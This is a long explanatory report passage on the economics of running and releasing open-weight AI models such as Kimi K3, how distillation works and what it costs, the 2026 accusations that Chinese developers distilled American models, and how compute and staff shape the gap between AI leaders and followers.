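AMD puts the actual download at 1.56 terabytes. About half of the difference comes from scaling factors, the extra 8-bit numbers that each set the range for a group of 32 weights. The rest comes from the roughly 2% of weights that Moonshot stored in 16 bits.

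K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token. Almost every layer contains 896 small networks called experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. Two further experts process every token. This design saves much computation but no memory, because the router may pick different experts for the next token.

Dugan (2026), in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, worked out the hardware for DigitalOcean, a cloud company that rents out chips and sells access to K3. Dugan took the weights to be 1.4 terabytes and added 60 to 75 gigabytes for a single user's conversation and the running software. That requires 19 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 11 of the newer H200s. The actual file is larger, and the same arithmetic then gives 21 or 12. Neither chip can calculate directly with K3's 4-bit weights, so both lose some of the speed the format offers.

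The practical minimum for running K3 is one server with eight of the latest chips. AMD loaded the model onto eight of its MI355X chips and tested it on 1,319 school-level maths problems. It estimated that the weights and one million-token conversation would fill 71% of the memory, but it did not report how fast the model ran. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but the hosting company Northflank says this is for services with many users and that Moonshot has not published a minimum.

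| Way of using K3 | Approximate price in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | $3 per million tokens sent to the model, $15 per million it writes |
| Renting one server with eight AMD MI350X chips | $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month |
| Renting 64 such chips at the same rate | $305 an hour, or $222,000 a month |

At these prices, running K3 privately rarely saves an individual money. Dugan estimated that a heavy user might use 50 million tokens a month, which would cost at most $750 through the API. Renting a server would become cheaper than the API at around 40 such users. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate uses the higher output price for every token and excludes the wages of whoever maintains the server. An organisation may still accept the extra cost to keep its data private or to be sure the model will not change.

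Fine-tuning K3 takes more memory than running it, because training needs more precise numbers. At 16 bits each, the weights alone take up 5.6 terabytes. A common way of updating every weight needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 45 terabytes. That would fill the memory of about 150 of AMD's MI355X chips. Training a small set of additional weights instead needs far less memory.

Cloud companies, large firms, governments and well-funded universities can therefore run K3, but fewer can fully retrain it. As a workaround for individuals, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes a second-hand server with two processors and a lot of ordinary memory. This could work because the server reads only a small part of the model for each token, but ordinary memory is much slower than the memory on AI chips.

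Smaller models are far easier to run. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August, has 30 billion weights and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta cut this to under 20, so the model runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Muse Spark Open lies between the two and fits on a pair of Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

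Users of small models give up some capability. In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best models for different kinds of hardware on a general index of AI ability. The best model that fits on one server was ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points below.

People who cannot run a large model themselves can pay a hosting company to run it for them. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, handles a lot of this traffic. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. These figures cover only requests made through OpenRouter, so they exclude most use of ChatGPT and Claude.

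Released models can still be difficult to deploy. In a survey of developers for Mozilla, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Respondents most often complained about the cost of infrastructure (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models were not good enough.

### Why companies release weights

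A company that gives away its weights lets competitors sell access to its model. It loses less business this way if its model is not the best, because customers who want the best would have gone elsewhere anyway. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta returned to open release in August partly to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

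Open release also attracts developers. The Llama models gave Meta influence over the tools and habits of people who build with AI, even while its rivals earned more from selling access. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes how a model's owner can also learn from developers' adaptations and use that knowledge to improve its next model.

Some companies can profit from open models without charging for them. Nvidia sells chips and does not want to depend on a few large AI companies that could design their own. Lambert argues in *Interconnects* that this gives Nvidia a financial reason to support open models, which allow many more organisations to become customers. Amazon rents out computers and makes its own chips, so it can also profit when customers run a free model on its hardware.

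A developer may also release weights because it lacks the chips to serve every customer itself, since hosting companies can then serve the rest. This matters most in China, where American export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) reports that demand for K3 surged within 48 hours and put Moonshot under pressure. The surge cannot explain the decision to release the weights, because Moonshot had already promised them on the day it launched the model, but the company may have expected to run short of chips.

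Some developers also release models because they believe in openness. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay in August arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Lambert builds open models because he thinks openness helps science and safety. In Meta's case, such beliefs are hard to separate from self-interest because, as Nolan points out, the argument also sets the company apart from its rivals and may win it political support.

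The case against release is mostly financial. A closed model earns more from API fees in the short run, and an open one helps competitors. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, from March 2026, argues that very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models. Giving a model away to strengthen another line of business is hard to sustain when competing well costs billions of dollars, and it gets harder as costs rise.

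### Who released weights in 2026

Meta moved away from open weights and then returned to them. In April it launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In August it released Muse Glimmer, which it had trained on Muse Spark's answers, and in October it published the weights of a later version of Muse Spark. By then it had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026).

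Moonshot withholds the weights of its best models for a much shorter time. It offered K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November.

| Company | Main open-weight releases in 2026 | Terms and exceptions |
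|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July), K3.1 Pro (November) | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement for K3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (February), GLM-5.2 (June), GLM-5.3 (August, after a delay) | GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for companies above $10 billion in revenue |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | Permissive licence |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 (February) | Kept Qwen3-Max-Thinking closed |
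| Meta | Muse Glimmer (August), Muse Spark Open (October) | Kept Muse Wonder closed |
| OpenAI | None in Lambert's October list of key releases | Released gpt-oss in August 2025; keeps GPT-6 closed |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small (November) | The top American open model until Ergo, according to Lambert |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 4 Super (December) | Publishes much of the training data for its Nemotron models |
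| Amazon | Ergo (December) | Revenue-sharing licence with rules on acceptable use |

None of the three companies with the strongest models releases its best models for download. Google releases its smaller Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed, and Anthropic keeps all its Claude models closed.

Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* predicted that more and more companies would release small models while fewer and fewer would release fully open ones near the frontier. The second half of 2026 only partly fits this prediction. Moonshot, Meta and Amazon all released very large models, Amazon a few months after shutting its advanced AI lab. But none of the three models is fully open, and all have custom licences.

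Several of these licences are meant to make money from open release. Moonshot AI lets any organisation use K3 internally for free. Its licence requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3", in addition to the separate agreement for large hosting companies. Lambert notes that such branding rules have rarely stuck and that courts have yet to test many of the licence terms. In *Podcast #21* (2026), recorded after Ergo's release, he said it was still unclear whether revenue sharing was working for the companies, and that the answer would help show whether this wave of releases would last.

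## Training on another model's answers

A developer that cannot download a closed model can still distil it by saving its answers and training a student model on them.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) pointed out that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies that distil another company's model to build a competing product.

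### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way for a company to shrink its own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked on image and speech recognition at Google, trained a small network to reproduce the predictions of a large one because the most accurate systems were too expensive to run for millions of users.

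A classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative too. In Hinton and colleagues' example, it may assign only a tiny probability to a picture of a BMW being a garbage truck, but that is still many times higher than the probability it assigns to a carrot. The label "BMW" alone doesn't give a student model this information.

For a language model, the possible answers are the tokens that could come next. The network calculates a score z for each token and converts the scores into probabilities:

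p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra a score of 5, Sydney 3 and Perth 0. If these were the only options, their probabilities at T = 1 would be 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. At T = 4 they would be 52.8%, 32.0% and 15.1%. A higher temperature makes the teacher's scores for unlikely answers easier for the student to learn.

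The student learns by reducing a loss with two parts:

loss = a × T² × (−Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> log q<sub>i</sub>) + (1 − a) × (−log q<sub>correct</sub>)

In the first part, p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, both at temperature T. This part is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The second part uses the student's probability for the true answer at temperature 1. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results by giving the second part much less weight. A higher temperature weakens the training signal from the first part by a factor of roughly T², so the T² in the formula offsets this.

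On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network (the student) was also trained to match the probabilities of the large one (the teacher), it made 74. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's resulting bias against predicting 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

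### Learning from text alone

Someone who uses a closed model through an API usually gets only text. The student's developer therefore treats each of the teacher's answers as if it were the correct one and trains the student to make it more likely:

loss = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log q(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here x is the question, y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gives that token based on everything before it. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples written by a machine. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that, strictly speaking, "distillation" should mean only training on the teacher's full probabilities, but few people in the current dispute use it that way.

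Text carries less information per example. Suppose a student model currently assigns 60% to Canberra, 10% to Sydney and 30% to Perth. The table shows how each kind of training changes the student's scores, before scaling by the developer's chosen step size.

| Token | Push when the student sees the teacher's probabilities | Push when the student sees only the answer "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +0.28 | +0.40 |
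| Sydney | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| Perth | −0.29 | −0.30 |

A student trained with the probabilities learns from one example that Sydney is a much more natural mistake than Perth, while a student trained on the text alone learns to avoid both. If the developer sampled the same question many times, Sydney would appear in about 12% of the answers, and the average push would match the first column. A developer without access to the probabilities can make up for the missing information by collecting more answers.

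### What the answers cost

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It did not publish their length. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, and the price was $15 per million tokens, which Anthropic has charged for output from its mid-priced Sonnet models, the total would be:

16 million × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion tokens

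32,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $480,000

The estimate leaves out the cost of the questions and depends heavily on the length of the answers. Lambert has suggested about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would raise the cost to $2.4 million. Either sum is a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system from scratch.

Training on the answers also takes little compute. One pass over 32 billion tokens with a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, estimated at six operations per token for each weight in use. That is a hundredth of the compute the K2 Team used to pretrain its largest model. The student's developer still needs a pretrained model to start from, millions of useful questions and a way to discard bad answers.

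### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Alpaca, a Stanford model that cost less than $600, prompted many attempts to copy ChatGPT. One successor was Vicuna, whose developers put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how well other models could imitate ChatGPT. They gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, including about 50,000 from a site called ShareGPT, and fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the imitation answers as equal or better.

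On benchmarks, however, the broad imitations did no better than the models they started from at factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, and sometimes did worse. The researchers also tried a narrower approach, training only on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers that they had ChatGPT write in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual knowledge.

| Model | Natural Questions score |
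|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 |
| The same after broad imitation | 10 |
| The same after narrow imitation | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 |
| The same after broad imitation | 15 |
| The same after narrow imitation | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

The imitations' style had swayed the crowd workers. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, the best-trained imitation 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83% of the time. The imitations' answers also sounded as confident as ChatGPT's, even when entirely wrong, and raters who did not know the subject missed the mistakes.

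Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. Fine-tuning a model to repeat facts it didn't learn in pretraining may even teach it to guess. They found that using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. They also expected imitation to work well between two developers with equally good base models. This qualification became more important as open-weight models improved.

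The imitation models also learned from ChatGPT to decline certain requests, so they produced less toxic text than the original LLaMA. American officials and companies now warn that distilled models lack safeguards, which can happen when the developer leaves the refusals out of the training data.

### Copying reasoning in 2025

Reasoning traces gave imitators something better to copy than ChatGPT's finished answers.

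*s1* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from an experimental Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The researchers chose the questions for difficulty, variety and quality. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, which has only 30 problems, rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, a gain of nine correct answers. Part of the gain came from stopping the model from finishing its answer and adding the word "Wait" to make it think longer.

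A thousand examples cannot teach a model much mathematics, so Qwen must already have had most of the ability it needed and learned from the traces to work longer and more carefully. This fits the view of Gudibande and colleagues that fine-tuning draws out abilities a model acquired in pretraining.

DeepSeek ran a larger version of the experiment with its own model. It fine-tuned several smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1, which Epoch AI puts at about 4 billion tokens, and used no reinforcement learning. Epoch says in a footnote that the smaller models were trained on full output probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, so the results show what training on text alone can achieve.

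| Model | Examples | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | – | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 800,000 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 800,000 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 800,000 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| s1, 32 billion | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

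MATH is a set of competition problems, mostly easier than the AIME's, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. The smaller student models kept up well on MATH but fell further behind on the AIME and GPQA Diamond.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this model scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps, while the model trained on R1's examples scored 72.6%. For a small model, copying good reasoning worked better than discovering it by trial and error, and used much less computing power.

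### When a teacher saves computing power

Developers also use distillation during pretraining, training the student on ordinary text to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, measured when this is worthwhile. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens.

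"Distillation Scaling Laws" counts the computing power needed to train the student, run the teacher over the student's data, and train the teacher. If a developer has to do all three to get a single student, ordinary training is the better choice. If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student for the same computing power, up to a limit that rises with the student's size. Beyond that limit ordinary training catches up, because a student with enough text can learn as much as it is able to without a teacher.

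A follower that distils a rival's model has an advantage because the rival has already paid to train the teacher. But the follower cannot use the exact method from the experiments through a text-only API. The experiments also measured how well models predict web text, which is a very different task from writing software.

Busbridge and colleagues found that as the teacher model improved, the student model at first improved too, then levelled off and eventually got worse, an effect they call the capacity gap. A very capable teacher's predictions are too hard for the student to imitate. The outcome depends on how well each model can learn, which depends on more than its size. In some runs, the student ended up better than its teacher, so a teacher's ability does not strictly limit its student's.

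### What is harder to copy

Long tasks are a harder test of imitation than exam questions. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to fix a bug, including reading files, running commands and editing code. A student that chooses the right action 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake would finish a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 200-step task only 13% of the time. A student trained mostly on successful runs has seen few examples of how to recover from its own errors. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) makes this argument about long agentic tasks and concludes that imitation passes on the teacher's answers but not its ability to recover.

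Reinforcement learning can fill this gap, because the student learns from its own mistakes. Epoch AI, citing Lambert, expects companies will still have to build the practice environments and do this training themselves.

Developers often hide their models' reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) argues that when the teacher's reasoning is hidden, standard distillation does not work on customer-service tasks in which an agent books flights or helps shoppers. The teacher's visible actions are still valuable, because a weaker model rarely completes such tasks by itself and so has few successes to learn from.

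Besides supplying answers, a teacher model can write practice problems or grade a student model's attempts, and the student can then learn from its own work. Gudibande and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2023 but did not test it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. Experiments that train a student only on copied answers may therefore underestimate what a company can get from an API.

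### The accusations of February 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that others had tried to distil their models. According to Lawfare, Google described one attempt involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gave the most detail. The company said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, breaching its terms of use and its ban on commercial access from China.

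| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to each company with high confidence, using network addresses and other technical records, and that some of the records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

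DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, even though it was the best known of the three. At 10,000 tokens each, its 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. That is enough to help with a particular skill but seems too little to explain a whole frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, more than 600 times the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used in 2023. By 2026, then, a company could collect the enormous amount of data that they had said broad imitation would need.

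In April the White House made similar accusations in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios wrote that distillation let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He acknowledged that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

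### The September advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, in NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026). They said that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI work. They also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

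The section on DeepSeek lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which is based on V3. These dates are a problem because DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before that period ended, although it published an updated R1 on 28 May.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Out before the first R1? | Out before the May update? |
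|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | No | By six days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not exact product names. They may refer to small versions of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

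Eight of the twelve models had not been publicly released when R1 came out, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared well after the period the agencies gave. The most charitable explanation is that the agencies used "R1 and V3" to mean the whole series, since DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3 until late 2025. DeepSeek may well have distilled all twelve models at some point. But those eight models cannot have contributed to the R1 that surprised the industry in January 2025, and the agencies did not distinguish between versions.

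The agencies also called DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At API prices, even 10 billion tokens of this data would add only $150,000. If DeepSeek did rely on American companies' models, the figure also leaves out the much larger amount those companies spent developing them. The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

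### China's reply

The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, the state-run *Global Times* reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused the United States of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if it used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the claims as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

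China's commerce ministry has reportedly mostly called distillation normal, rather than denying that it took place. In July it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). That may be true, but DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. The American complaint is partly about breaking those terms. In meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the activity could also amount to theft of intellectual property.

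### What Chinese documents show

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review, made public in November, of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Distillation in China had spread from university experiments to ordinary industrial use, and companies were building software to automate it and employing specialists to prepare the data. In these documents, the government encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper but did not tell companies to use American models.

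Academic researchers have described their projects openly, and the projects are fairly small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to do the planning.

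Alibaba's researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained small Qwen models on the result. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for an answer once and can use it many times.

These documents leave little doubt that distillation of American models is common in China. They contain much less information about the leading Chinese models, because companies have little reason to publish details of training that breaks a supplier's terms. None of the examples measures how much worse a model would have been without the American model's answers.

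### How much of the catching up it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In April, Toner saw strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models but thought it unlikely to be the main reason they could follow so quickly. She stressed that distillation only speeds up or replaces some stages of training and cannot copy a whole model.

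Epoch AI estimated that distilling R1 into Qwen models reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond. The difference suggests that a single benchmark can be very misleading. There is little evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Epoch AI guessed that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broadly capable model by a factor of several, and by more for one narrow skill.

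Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation made a follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about threefold. That would be a large benefit, but the follower would still have to close the remaining gap by other means. The leader can also distil its own best models, including unreleased ones, so distillation narrows the gap by less than the follower's full gain.

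The history of reasoning models is also evidence against distillation as the main cause. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The OpenAI answers in its pretraining data probably helped a little, but OpenAI had hidden the raw reasoning traces that would have been most useful to copy.

The case that distillation played a larger role is stronger for more recent models. The alleged campaigns grew from 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek to 13 million for MiniMax, and they focused on coding and tool use, where Chinese models have since improved quickly. One company allegedly redirected half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that the answers were useful. Anthropic claims only that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and it adds that distilling on this scale also requires advanced chips.

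The answer also depends on how one measures the gap. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are more likely to do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require broad knowledge. If so, distillation explains more of the improvement in Chinese models' test scores than of the improvement in their usefulness. The public evidence indicates that distillation helps substantially in post-training, but it does not prove the official's stronger claim. A proper test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with American models' answers and one without, and no company accused of distillation has published such a comparison.

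## Compute, skill and the falling cost of catching up

A follower can read the leader's papers, download open-weight models and train on answers from a rival's model, but it still needs computing power, data and experienced staff. The leaders have more of all three. Their lead in any capability is temporary, however, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly.

### What the leaders spend on compute

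Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and OpenAI about $16.3 billion, according to reports cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so OpenAI spent more than 24 times as much as those two companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips (90% interval: 1.25–2.19 million) and Anthropic more than a million.

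Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had under half. A newcomer with enough money could therefore rent a great deal of compute, unless export rules prevented it.

Final training runs account for a small share of these budgets. Anthropic spent about $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following February, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Epoch AI also reports that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so the leaders' papers have not freed them from running their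 own experiments.

Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, borrowed from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

The exponents are assumptions, but they give a rough idea of how much having less compute slows a follower. A follower with equally good researchers and a tenth of the compute would progress at 0.1<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 35%, of the leader's speed. To keep pace, it would need 6.6 times as many researchers.

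A small budget also reduces the value of other people's discoveries, because many methods work better in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example. Splitting a network into experts, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, might multiply efficiency by only 1.1 in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but by 4 in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>.

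### Staff and data

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that the American salaries are about twice the Chinese ones even after adjusting for purchasing power. It guesses that pay is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

Working with few chips pushes researchers to look for efficient methods, and a risky idea that fails wastes less money in a small run than in a large one. DeepSeek devised GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1, and a form of attention that needs less memory. Even so, Epoch AI expects the leaders to discover more, because they can hire the best people and test more ideas. The transformer (the network design behind nearly all language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.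 This history is only weak evidence that compute matters, since some of those ideas may not have needed much of it.

Data was a smaller obstacle in the GPT-3 era, when a follower could collect enough web text for under a million dollars. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) thought that text was not yet limiting general-purpose models, but cited a forecast that good text might run out by 2026. They added that a company with exclusive access to much of the best data could gain a considerable advantage. Reinforcement learning has since created a need for practice tasks as well. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's training data and methods. Anthropic does not publish these environments, so a follower has to build its own.

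### Making up for a tenfold gap

Followers can try to get more from their compute by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on answers from the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could put them ahead. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new algorithm doubles everyone's efficiency, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

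Copying can be fast. In late 2020 DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. About seven months later, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train as AlphaFold 2. It was nearly as accurate, scoring 80% on one standard measure compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%.

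Leading AI companies also copy each other, and they are well placed to do it quickly. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. A slower company might need three months for a new training run even if it understood the method immediately, and the leaders would keep improving meanwhile.

Distillation helps followers more selectively, and Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold. Overall, Epoch AI thinks companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot close the whole gap, but it does not rule this out, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

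That judgement is about matching the leader at the same moment. Reaching today's frontier later is much easier.

### More access, and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues describe the falling cost of AI with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars in training compute. The price of chips determines how many operations, b, this buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance, p, of the resulting model:

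b = f<sub>h</sub>(i)

p = f<sub>a</sub>(b) = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))

Here f<sub>h</sub> stands for hardware and f<sub>a</sub> for algorithms. Performance means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Both functions improve over time, so the same investment buys more performance each year.

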